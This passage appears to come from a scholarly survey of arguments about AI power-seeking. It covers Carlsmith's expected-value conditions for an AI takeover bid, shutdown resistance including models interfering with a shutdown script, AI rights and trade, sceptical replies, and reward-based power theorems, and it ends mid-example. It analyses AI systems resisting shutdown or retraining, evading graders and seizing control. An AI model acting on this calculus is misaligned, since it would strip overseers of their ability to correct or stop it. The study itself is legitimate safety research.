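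Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent's preferences may change once someone asks it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. This reply, like the off-switch game, depends on the agent giving some weight to what people want.

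Another approach is to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Cullen and colleagues did this with simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. Thorstad objects that such agents would often be less useful. An agent might choose at random between running for two steps and running for five, no matter how many more coins it could collect in five.

### Short and limited tasks

An agent has much less reason to resist interruption during a short task. If the risk of interruption is 1 per cent a month, the risk during a one-day task is about 0.03 per cent. Making itself impossible to stop would raise the agent's chance of finishing by no more than that, and even a one in a thousand chance of provoking a shutdown would lower it by more. Clark's argument likewise does not apply to an agent whose planning horizon is shorter than its task, or to a goal that the agent can hand over to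 a process that will continue without it.

To remove an AI system's reason to resist shutdown, its goal has to be limited as well as its task. If the goal is only to finish a translation by tonight, turning the system off tomorrow doesn't interfere with that goal, but if the goal is for the translation to remain available forever, the system could still have a reason to resist.

An agent might also resist shutdown without calculating that it would gain anything. In some experiments, models interfered with a shutdown script when their only task was to finish a set of maths problems. According to Chin, the researchers suggested that training may have rewarded the models for getting round obstacles. A system with that habit could treat an off switch as an obstacle even when it had almost nothing to lose by stopping.

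## The conditional view: when a bid for dominance would pay

If power would help an AI system get one of the things it wants, the system has some incentive to seek it. Whether it acts on that incentive depends on everything else it wants and on what could go wrong, which can give it better reasons not to seek dominance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a framework around this point in a 2025 essay, part of a series on how to solve the alignment problem. He thinks writers on AI risk, himself included, have often been vague about it.

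### What a system would need before it sought power

Carlsmith asks when an AI system would "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended. It would first need the kind of agency that involves making plans and comparing them. Its plans also have to drive what it does, whereas a language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their effect on any business. Finally, the system has to stick to its plan, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon gives up.

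An AI system must also think of going rogue before it can choose to. Most employees never consider embezzling money, and would reject the idea if they did. A burglar with no conscience might fail to notice how easy it would be to rob his elderly neighbour. Carlsmith thinks depending on oversights like the burglar's would be worrying, because a superintelligence would have to keep making them for us to stay safe.

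The system must also care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computing power, but it wouldn't have time to get it. Carlsmith sees little commercial reason to build systems that care about the whole future, but people will want systems that can help a company grow for five years or manage their retirement savings. A long horizon could also arise by accident, for example if a system that learned to avoid harm came to care about harm in the distant future.

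Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce systems with roughly this agency and these motives. He is much less sure that such systems would have enough incentive to go rogue.

### Weighing a bid against the alternative

Carlsmith explains these incentives with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Her decision depends on four attitudes:

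- Satisfaction: how happy she is with her present job and salary.
- Ambition: how much she wants $10 million and a life on the run.
- Inhibition: how much she minds lying and stealing to get it.
- Failure aversion: how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, especially one that ends in her arrest.

The same comparison applies to an AI system that could try to take control. Let *p* be its chance of success, *S* the value it places on success, *F* the value it places on failure, and *N* the value of its best cooperative option. If it maximises expected utility, it will seek control only if

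*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*

Ambition raises *S*, and inhibition lowers it. With invented values of 100 for success, −50 for failure and 40 for cooperation, a bid has a higher expected value than cooperation only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent.

| Case | *S* | *F* | *N* | A bid pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | −50 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Cooperation is more satisfying | 100 | −50 | 70 | 0.80 |
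| Inhibition takes 20 from the value of success | 80 | −50 | 40 | 0.69 |
| Both changes together | 80 | −50 | 70 | 0.92 |
| Failure is much worse | 100 | −200 | 40 | 0.80 |

A system with an 85 per cent chance of success would still make the bid after either of the first two changes, but not after both. This is one reason Carlsmith wants developers to combine imperfect measures, including some that shape what a system wants and others that limit what it can do. Societies prevent crime in the same way, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. For ethical as well as practical reasons, Carlsmith is wary of deliberately making failure worse for an AI system.

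The formula is simpler than his framework, which assumes only that AI systems give more weight to likelier outcomes, not that they calculate expected utility exactly. Inhibition could also lower the value of failure, since a system that lies and then fails has still lied. If inhibition lowers both *S* and *F* by 20, the bid needs a chance of success above 73 per cent, instead of 69.

### Easy takeovers and difficult ones

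Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting AI systems to seek control depends on imagining one that could take over very easily and by many routes. If success is almost certain, the system can ignore the consequences of failure. With a 99.9 per cent chance of success, a bid at the starting values is worth 99.85, so the system would prefer cooperation only if it were almost as good as ruling the world. Having many routes to control also makes the system's inhibitions matter less. A system that refuses to lie can look for a route that involves no lying, or one that involves nothing it counts as lying.

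If a takeover is certain to succeed, the system needs only a slight preference for control over cooperation to attempt it. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, an AI whose task is to make a single paperclip takes over the world to be extra sure that it has succeeded. The example is much less convincing if the takeover could fail. If the system is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has made its paperclip, and people would destroy the paperclip after a failed takeover, then a takeover is worth attempting only if it is more than 99.9 per cent likely to succeed.

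When control is harder to get, the details of the bid matter more. Carlsmith points out that a system might have to damage the world to gain control, which would make control less attractive. It might also need allies with different goals, who would want a share. Suppose a system values sole control at 100, shared control at 30, and cooperation at 40. It would not join a coalition to take control, even one that was certain to win.

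Critics have also questioned whether extreme power serves most goals much better than moderate power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) replies that large amounts of power would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts. This is a good reason to think that *S* is greater than *N*, which is enough for a bid to pay when takeover is easy. When takeover is hard, the size of the difference also matters. The philosopher Christian Tarsney likewise finds, using a mathematical analysis, that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

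Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence could take over by itself if AI capabilities rise very fast. But he doesn't think this is certain. Slightly weaker AI systems, some of them inside the laboratory that built the superintelligence, would already have strengthened computer security, and other laboratories would have powerful systems of their own.

He is less hopeful about avoiding what he calls global vulnerability, in which people keep control only because AI systems choose not to take it or because efforts to restrict those systems succeed. People who rely on some AI systems to restrain another are in trouble if the systems cooperate against them or if each goes rogue separately. But a coalition of AI systems would have to agree on how to divide what it won, and its members would need a reason to prefer one another to human partners.

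### When taking beats trading

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the choice between trading and taking into a mathematical model in 2016. Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values that it places on the final state of each region:

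*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ

It chooses whichever possible sequence of actions gives the highest total.

One of these regions could be where people live. Even if the agent doesn't care what happens there, it might still have a use for the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it produces resources without permanently using any up, as when solar panels return the energy used to build them. They prove that if such a plan would let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without outside resources, every best strategy includes at least one action that produces resources in the people's region.

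This holds even if the agent cares a little about the people's region. If it could get a total utility of 100 from the other regions without the extra resources and 110 with them, it would still draw on the people's region as long as the state of that region could change its utility by less than 10. If the effect could be larger than that, the theorem would not determine what the agent does.

The theorem leaves open whether the agent would get resources by force or by trade. Suppose trade would bring the agent 30 units, while seizure would bring it 50 but use up 25. It would trade, because seizure would leave it with only 25. If it became powerful enough to seize the same 50 units while using up only 10, it would stop trading. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade can be a useful subgoal, as some of their critics had argued, but only while it brings in more than the agent could net by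 seizure.

A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates the danger. Each region is a row of places that each hold a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently leaves an X, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent is indifferent to the region where people live and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns everything in the people's region except perhaps one place. If it does care about that region, it burns the 0s or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0. People who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would be disappointed in both cases.

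This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks a powerful agent would leave people alone simply because it did not care about them. It is weaker evidence that the agent would risk a fight, because the agent in the model knows what every action will lead to, so no attempt can fail unexpectedly. Other agents are only parts of the environment, and it can predict their responses. In the earlier formula, *p* is always 1 and the value of failure never matters. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that real systems would have to approximate and might not find the best strategy.

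### Bids with poor odds or smaller aims

An AI system might also make a bid when its chances are poor. A system with what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage could do serious worldwide damage and kill ten million people or more, though it could not dominate the world. It would only need enough of the abilities that can do great damage, such as social manipulation or cyberwarfare, and wouldn't have to be superintelligent in every way.

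In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build systems that are not yet very capable, and each system suspects that another is stronger. Some systems turn on people even though they expect to fail, because they think their chances will only get worse.

In the formula, a stronger rival lowers *N*, the value of cooperation. If a system expects a rival to ruin its plans, *N* might fall from 40 to −30. With the other starting values unchanged, a bid would then be worth making at any chance of success above 13 per cent. If cooperation were as bad for the system as a failed bid, any chance of success would be enough. Most bids with such low odds would fail, but they could still kill millions of people and leave governments less able to deal with the next system.

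A system in this position might do better to seek only independence and, as Sotala suggests, protection from stronger AI systems. At the starting values, a bid for the world with a 65 per cent chance of success has an expected value of 47.5. If independence is worth 60, a bid for it with a 90 per cent chance of success and the same penalty for failure has an expected value of 49. The system would therefore bid for independence, although it would prefer to have the world.

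In another of Sotala's scenarios, no system has to make a bid for dominance. Companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because doing so is profitable, until they can no longer manage without it. A system that expected this would have a high value of *N*, and so good reason to wait. Waiting would avoid a conflict, but people could still lose control.

### Rights and contracts

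If AI systems attack because cooperation offers them too little, people could try to offer them more. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Corporations already have these rights, even though they aren't human.

Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, the developer has good reason to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The old system therefore has reason to resist, and the government would probably help the developer overcome that resistance. Salib and Goldstein model the situation with invented payoffs, and they count switching the AI off or retraining it as a human attack.

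| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better with peace than with war, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Legal penalties would not deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down.

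One possible remedy is a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein consider a version in which people must not delete AI systems but can still make them work nearly all the time. An AI that obeys gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and the people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

However, this works only with some payoffs. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave people with 2,999. They would then prefer to leave it alone, and the AI would prefer to attack. The AI might also doubt that people would keep a promise that made them worse off, especially if they feared it would soon be stronger than them.

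Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A treaty not to destroy each other would be useless, since the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. Salib and Goldstein suppose each bargain is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 bargains each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

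This calculation gives future bargains the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that if the future counted for less, the two sides would generally just need more bargains, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each bargain is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, so attacking is better. With these payoffs, trade can be better than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per bargain. Larger or more frequent bargains would make this condition easier to meet.

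Each side must also expect the other to keep trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each and the other payoffs stay the same, an agent should trade only if it thinks the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If trade is worth just 5,001, the agent would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and think legal rights could help by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

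People would also need to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI systems became better than people at every task. An AI that can do extremely valuable research loses a lot by spending an hour maintaining its own servers, so it may gain by paying a slower human to do it. This would stop working if the AI were short of something that people need to survive, such as energy, because it might then get more from using that energy itself than from any work people could do.

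### Whether bargains would last

Defenders of the strong view reply that bargains last only while neither side can easily defeat the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an AI system might trade with people as long as it was not much more powerful than all of them together. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect any deal to last only until the system could take over.

The formula supports them. At the starting values for success and failure, a system with a 50 per cent chance of winning would accept any cooperative arrangement worth at least 25. If its chance rose to 95 per cent, the arrangement would have to be worth at least 92.5, so people would have to offer it nearly everything it could get by force.

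*Against Coercion* (2026), which favours a social contract with AI, warns that a system that complied only because people threatened to delete it would pretend to cooperate until it was strong enough to stop. A system that cooperated only because trade was profitable might do the same.

Salib and Goldstein concede that trade would not restrain an almost all-powerful AI. They think an AI would have to be very powerful before trade stopped restraining it, since it would need to win quickly, without losing much or destroying what it wanted. But their own proposal could help an AI gain that power, because a system with property rights could use its earnings to buy computing power or political influence. For this reason, they would not give AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, or a general right to privacy. The law could also forbid AI systems to improve their capabilities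 without human oversight.

People could try to preserve the balance by keeping conflict dangerous for AI systems. Even an imperfect off switch could help. If it stopped 40 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, a system with a 90 per cent chance of winning would have only a 54 per cent chance, below the 60 per cent it would need at the starting values. Such measures would have to keep up with the system as it improved.

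Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, offers an answer that does not require a balance. In his model, a superintelligence wants zinc that people produce and is too strong for any government to punish. If it has rivals, it has reason to restrain itself because people can move to the territory of one that takes less. If it has no rivals, it controls everything that people will ever make, so it has reason to act like a ruler who taxes his subjects instead of a bandit who robs them once.

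Suppose a superintelligence could take 100 units of zinc this year but would then get only 10 in every later year, because people would have little reason to produce more. It could instead take a smaller share and get 40 units every year. The smaller share would be better for it if it valued next year's zinc more than two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could live for a very long time.

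Even a superintelligence with only one chance to steal might trade instead. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal, and promise to produce more if it paid in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people have no credible way to punish the superintelligence, they have nowhere to escape to, and the superintelligence is impatient.

This argument is about how a dominant AI system would treat people, so it gives the system little reason not to seek dominance. Thompson accepts that the superintelligence might enslave people, though he thinks a patient one would not harm them so much that they produced less.

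Patience would also protect people only while they were the best available producers. If machines on the same land took 100 units to build and made 60 units a year, they would bring in 20 more units a year than taxing people did. That gain would make up for the 100 units in five years, so a patient superintelligence would have good reason to replace its human workers.

Thompson warns that designing AI systems to care only about the near future could backfire, because an impatient superintelligence would take everything immediately. Carlsmith regards such a short horizon as a safeguard. A short horizon could therefore make a system less likely to seek dominance, but more destructive if it were already dominant.

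## The sceptical view: a useful subgoal need not be pursued

Carlsmith thinks an AI system might seek control if an attempt were likely enough to succeed and the alternatives were poor. Sceptics think the usual arguments give much less reason to expect this. The philosophers David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow deny that we can infer much about what an agent would do from the usefulness of power. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker think the desire for dominance is a product of human evolution that people have mistaken for a feature of intelligence.

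### Being useful, being pursued and being pursued to the end

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, starts from Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, which moves from what would help agents to what they would do. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds another, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: several things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
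- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically.

An agent usually has several goals, so the fact that power would help with one of them does not show that the agent would sacrifice the rest to get it. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might sometimes compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them for a large gain.

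An agent that pursues a useful subgoal may still limit how far it goes to achieve it. Most people try to earn money, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Most people would expect to fail, but Thorstad thinks they also find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing.

The bank example is useful because it assumes the robber will get away with it. Carlsmith's view is least reassuring when a takeover would be easy, since the risk of failure no longer deters the system. Thorstad's scruples would stop him from robbing the bank even if he were sure to succeed, but an AI system would need scruples of its own to refrain from an easy takeover.

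### How misaligned a system would have to be

A defender of the strong view can reply that AI systems may lack such scruples, because developers will fail to give them the intended goals. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be unlikely to overthrow humanity to get them to drink more.

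He describes two kinds of misalignment that might be extreme enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", the system values something else so much that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system would gain 100 units of other things it values by taking control, and that a well-aligned system would count the harm to people as a loss of a million units. A system that gave the harm only a thousandth of its proper weight would still leave people in control, because it would lose 1,000 units to gain 100. Control would become attractive only if the system gave the harm less than one ten-thousandth of its proper weight.

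The gains from control outweigh the harm more easily if the goal is open-ended. If the system gained one unit for every star it controlled and could reach ten million stars, it would seek control even if it gave the harm its full weight. Thorstad's point about degrees is therefore weaker against the kind of agent Bostrom worries about, which values every extra unit of resources equally.

Researchers have two main explanations of how training could produce the wrong goals. One is that developers reward something that only approximates what they want. Thorstad mentions a system that put a bucket over its head because its designers rewarded it for seeing fewer dry tomato plants. Russell imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs.

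The other explanation is that a system learns a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere. The key-collecting system in Salib's argument did this, as did a system that learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then destroyed the forest in other environments.

Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that developers need not give a superintelligence its goals as a bare formula. Language models learn from text on nearly every area of human knowledge, so they can understand what people mean by an instruction. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it said no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. He expects mistakes about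 goals to become rarer and less serious as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments.

This is a good answer to the fear that a superintelligence would misunderstand its instructions, but a weaker one to the fear that it would understand them and pursue a different goal. GPT-4o described what it would do in an imaginary case, and Thorstad accepts that a system that aimed to disempower people would have good reason not to tell them. Models' behaviour when they can act on real computers is better evidence than their answers about tumours.

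Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that the claim is false. He extends the criticism to theorems about power-seeking.

### Gallow's agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligence would have desires and that, unless designers take care, we should treat those desires as randomly selected from all possible ones. He thinks people could reasonably question both assumptions. He then works out what such an agent, which he calls Sia, would be likely to do.

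Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would help an agent from what it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him, but he is unlikely to pursue it, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power much more easily. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the desires of Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence. His answer seems only partly right, because whatever Sia wanted, greater ability would usually make her attempts quicker and less likely to fail.

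*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to promote a goal. The paper examines existing accounts of promotion and casts doubt on whether they can support a dangerous form of convergence.

In Gallow's model, the world could turn out in a finite number of ways, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. *D*(*W*) is how much she desires world *W*.

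Her desires count as random if they meet three conditions. The expected value of *D* is the same for every world. For each world, *D* is as likely to exceed that value by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. And we learn nothing about how much she desires one world from learning how much she desires another.

Gallow proves that, given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If she can only choose between surviving and dying, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, because she is as likely to want a world in which she dies as one in which she lives. The same is true of the choice between acquiring resources and leaving them alone.

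Gallow's worlds include Sia's own choices, so she can care about how she reaches an outcome as well as what it is. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi, for example, might not want to stop to turn people's atoms into something else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more support for survival as a subgoal by assuming that an agent could stay alive, do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, so that survival adds options without removing any. But Sia might regard those two outcomes as different and prefer the one in which she is dead.

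When Sia has more than two options, some can be likelier than others. Gallow finds three biases.

**Leaving less to chance.** For this result, Gallow also assumes that Sia's desires for each world follow the same bell curve. The spread of an act's possible expected utilities is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squares of its outcomes' probabilities. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. The act with four outcomes averages good worlds with bad ones, so it is less likely to be the best option or the worst. If Sia chooses between one act with a certain outcome and two acts with four equally likely outcomes each, she has about a 40 per cent chance of choosing the first and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of the others.

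Gallow doubts that this bias favours Bostrom's subgoals. If Sia made herself more intelligent, she might not be able to predict her later choices, so self-improvement could leave more to chance.

Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days and must take exactly one. The first prize has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so there is an 80 per cent chance that she lets it go and keeps her choices open. This bias towards keeping choices open appears whether she makes a plan at the start and sticks to it or decides each day while predicting her later choices.

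Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that would make her choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and chooses *a*, keeps them and chooses *b*, or changes them and chooses *a*. She keeps her desires in two of these, so if her desires for all three follow the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires agents to keep their goals, but Gallow claims only that they would do so more often than not in many decisions.

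A bias towards keeping choices open can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many start with a round of roulette, so if Sia chooses a plan at the start, she will probably play.

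Gallow does not think the three biases make it likely that Sia would exterminate humanity. People might threaten her desires, but they might also help her satisfy them. A world without people might offer her fewer choices, since other agents often force decisions on her. An attack could also leave a lot to chance, because she could not be sure how people would respond.

Even if a bias made extermination more likely, extermination could still be improbable. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably pick neither.

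The roulette example also shows how different Sia is from any system a company would build. An agent with work to do tomorrow has good reason not to play Russian roulette today. Giving Sia random desires is a fair way to test the claim that intelligence alone leads to certain subgoals, but developers train AI systems for particular kinds of work. Money, computers and continued operation help with many kinds of work, so real systems might converge on Bostrom's subgoals more than Sia does. Developers could also train these systems to respect limits. Gallow concludes that people need to study what desires future systems are likely to have.

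### Evolution and the wish to dominate

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans evolved from often violent primates, among whom intelligence was important for gaining social status. Other intelligent animals behave differently. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, though the males often fight over mates. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or a wish to rule.

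Pinker makes the same distinction in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He compares the fear of a robot takeover to a fear that jet planes will swoop down and seize our cattle because they now fly better than eagles. He adds in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* that a machine that turned people into paperclips because it was oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and give it power.

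Bostrom makes the same distinction in his orthogonality thesis, but uses it to argue that a superintelligence need not have goals that people would like. The argument for subgoals then requires only that the system have some goal, even an ordinary one.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online discussion in which Stuart Russell replied to LeCun and Zador. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk that the person will switch it off. Russell stressed that the robot has "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

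Zador objected that attacking people would be dangerous for a real robot because they would retaliate. If the person had a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robot, but pressing the button had a 2 per cent chance of provoking other people into stopping it, the robot would do better not to press the button. Russell's example shows that an agent can have reason to attack without any innate wish to dominate, but not that attacking would usually be its best plan.

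Zador also pointed out that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he was trying to avoid. So even if an agent has no reason to kill people, it may still have reason to keep them from interfering.

LeCun also argues that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He says designers can put safeguards into its objective, add more when problems appear, and build specialised AI systems to stop others that go wrong. He compares leaving out the safeguards to building cars without brakes. He also thinks subgoals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in objectives do.

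LeCun cited Facebook, where he worked, as an example of correction, saying it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as support for his own view, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both have a point, since Facebook chose a bad objective but was able to change it. A system with good reason to protect its objective might be much harder to correct.

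The evolution objection also assumes that nothing like natural selection acts on AI. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reports that Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, disagrees. He thinks competition among companies and armed forces is already a kind of natural selection and will make AI systems selfish and eager to dominate. But the result depends on which traits help a system spread. People bred dogs to be more obedient than wolves, and most customers will want obedient AI. Hendrycks's concern is more serious where a ruthless system would win a war or drive its owner's competitors out of business.

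### How the objections affect the three subgoals

| Objection | Capability gain | Threat removal | Reducing interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad: agents have other values | Weakens it little, since an agent can often grow without harming anyone | Weakens it most, since it could require disempowering people | Weakens it where resistance would do serious harm |
| Gallow: random desires favour few subgoals | Weakens it most, since he finds no general bias towards intelligence, technology or resources | Leaves it uncertain, since people may help or hinder | Weakens the case for resisting shutdown, but supports resisting retraining |
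| LeCun and Pinker: the wish to dominate comes from evolution | Weakens it little, since most tasks give reason enough | Weakens it most, if the agent would attack only from a wish to rule | Weakens it little, since shutdown can stop almost any task |

Overall, the sceptical arguments weaken the case for threat removal the most. That case already needed more premises than the cases for the other two subgoals, and an agent that cares about people at all has a direct reason not to pursue it.

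Gallow's objection about capability gain may be less reassuring, because developers are making AI systems more capable whether or not the systems seek this. The sceptical view is harder to defend for retraining, because Gallow's own model gives an agent some reason to resist it.

### Training agents for long tasks

Tarsney expects people to build increasingly goal-directed AI systems on purpose, although systems that only answer questions might never pursue anything for long. Developers can already combine a language model with software that carries out its plans, and systems that could replace human workers would be enormously valuable. METR's time horizons show how quickly AI systems are becoming able to do long tasks.

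Training on such tasks could weaken the scruples that Thorstad relies on. Suppose a system finishes 80 per cent of its tasks if it respects every restriction and 90 per cent if it ignores one that gets in its way. It scores a point for each finished task, but nothing if graders catch it breaking the restriction. If they catch it 10 per cent of the time, ignoring the restriction earns an average of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points per task, compared with 0.80 for obeying, so training would favour ignoring it. If graders caught it 20 per cent of the time, the average would fall to 0.72 and training would favour obedience.

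This gives some support to Goal Pursuit, because a system that learned to get round obstacles might also try to get round people who tried to stop it. It supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit much less. An employee who ignores a safety rule to meet a deadline is very far from wanting to overthrow the government. Training would lead to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only if the system extended the same habit to doing much greater harm, or acquired a goal that made such harm worthwhile.

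Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power, whatever they would gain from it. He argues that if people know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, they should think it as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so such preferences need not change whether most agents tend to seek power. Thorstad would deny that people know so little. Developers choose the training data and try to teach their systems to care about harm, which should make an aversion to seizing power more likely than an attraction to it. How much more likely depends on how well that training works.

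### How much probability is enough

The risk could be serious even if sceptics are right that most AI systems would never seek control. Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power "would be more than enough to worry about". In the debate, Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of aligning AI with human values, while Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1 per cent would amount to about eight million expected deaths among the 8.1 billion people alive today, not counting later generations.

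The risk also depends on the number of systems. If each of 100 systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of seeking control, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. But copies of the same model would not be independent, and a single rogue system might face 99 others that opposed it.

Thorstad thinks the great concern about AI among governments and donors requires an equally strong argument. Money and attention spent on this danger could go to poverty, global health or climate change instead. High stakes can justify acting on a small probability, but they are not evidence of how large that probability is.

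The estimated risk can vary enormously with the probabilities assumed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a powerful system pursues power, a 5 per cent chance that such a system would try to exterminate humanity, and a 20 per cent chance that it would succeed. The overall risk is 0.5 per cent, or about 40 million expected deaths. If each of the three probabilities were a tenth as large, expected deaths would fall to about 40,000. Tarsney thinks the most interesting probability to estimate is the chance that an agent seeks power even when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off.

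## What the mathematical results prove about power

Gallow gave an agent random desires and found little reason for it to gather resources or make itself more intelligent. Some other researchers have proved that, for most possible goals, an agent would tend to stay in operation, keep its options open or gain power. Their results depend heavily on how they define power and what they mean by "most".

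### States, rewards and power

The best-known theorem concerns reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) models the world as a finite set of states. The agent is always in one of them, and its actions move it from state to state. A reward function gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

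Later rewards may count for less. A reward *t* steps away counts for *γ*^*t* of its full value, where the discount rate *γ* lies between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent. When *γ* is 1, the agent maximises only its long-run average reward.

The power of a state *s* is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

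*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent gets that whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step. Power in this sense need not involve authority over anyone, so a hermit with a well-stocked workshop could have a lot of it.

In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can't undo this choice. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. If the agent shuts down, it stays in a single state forever.

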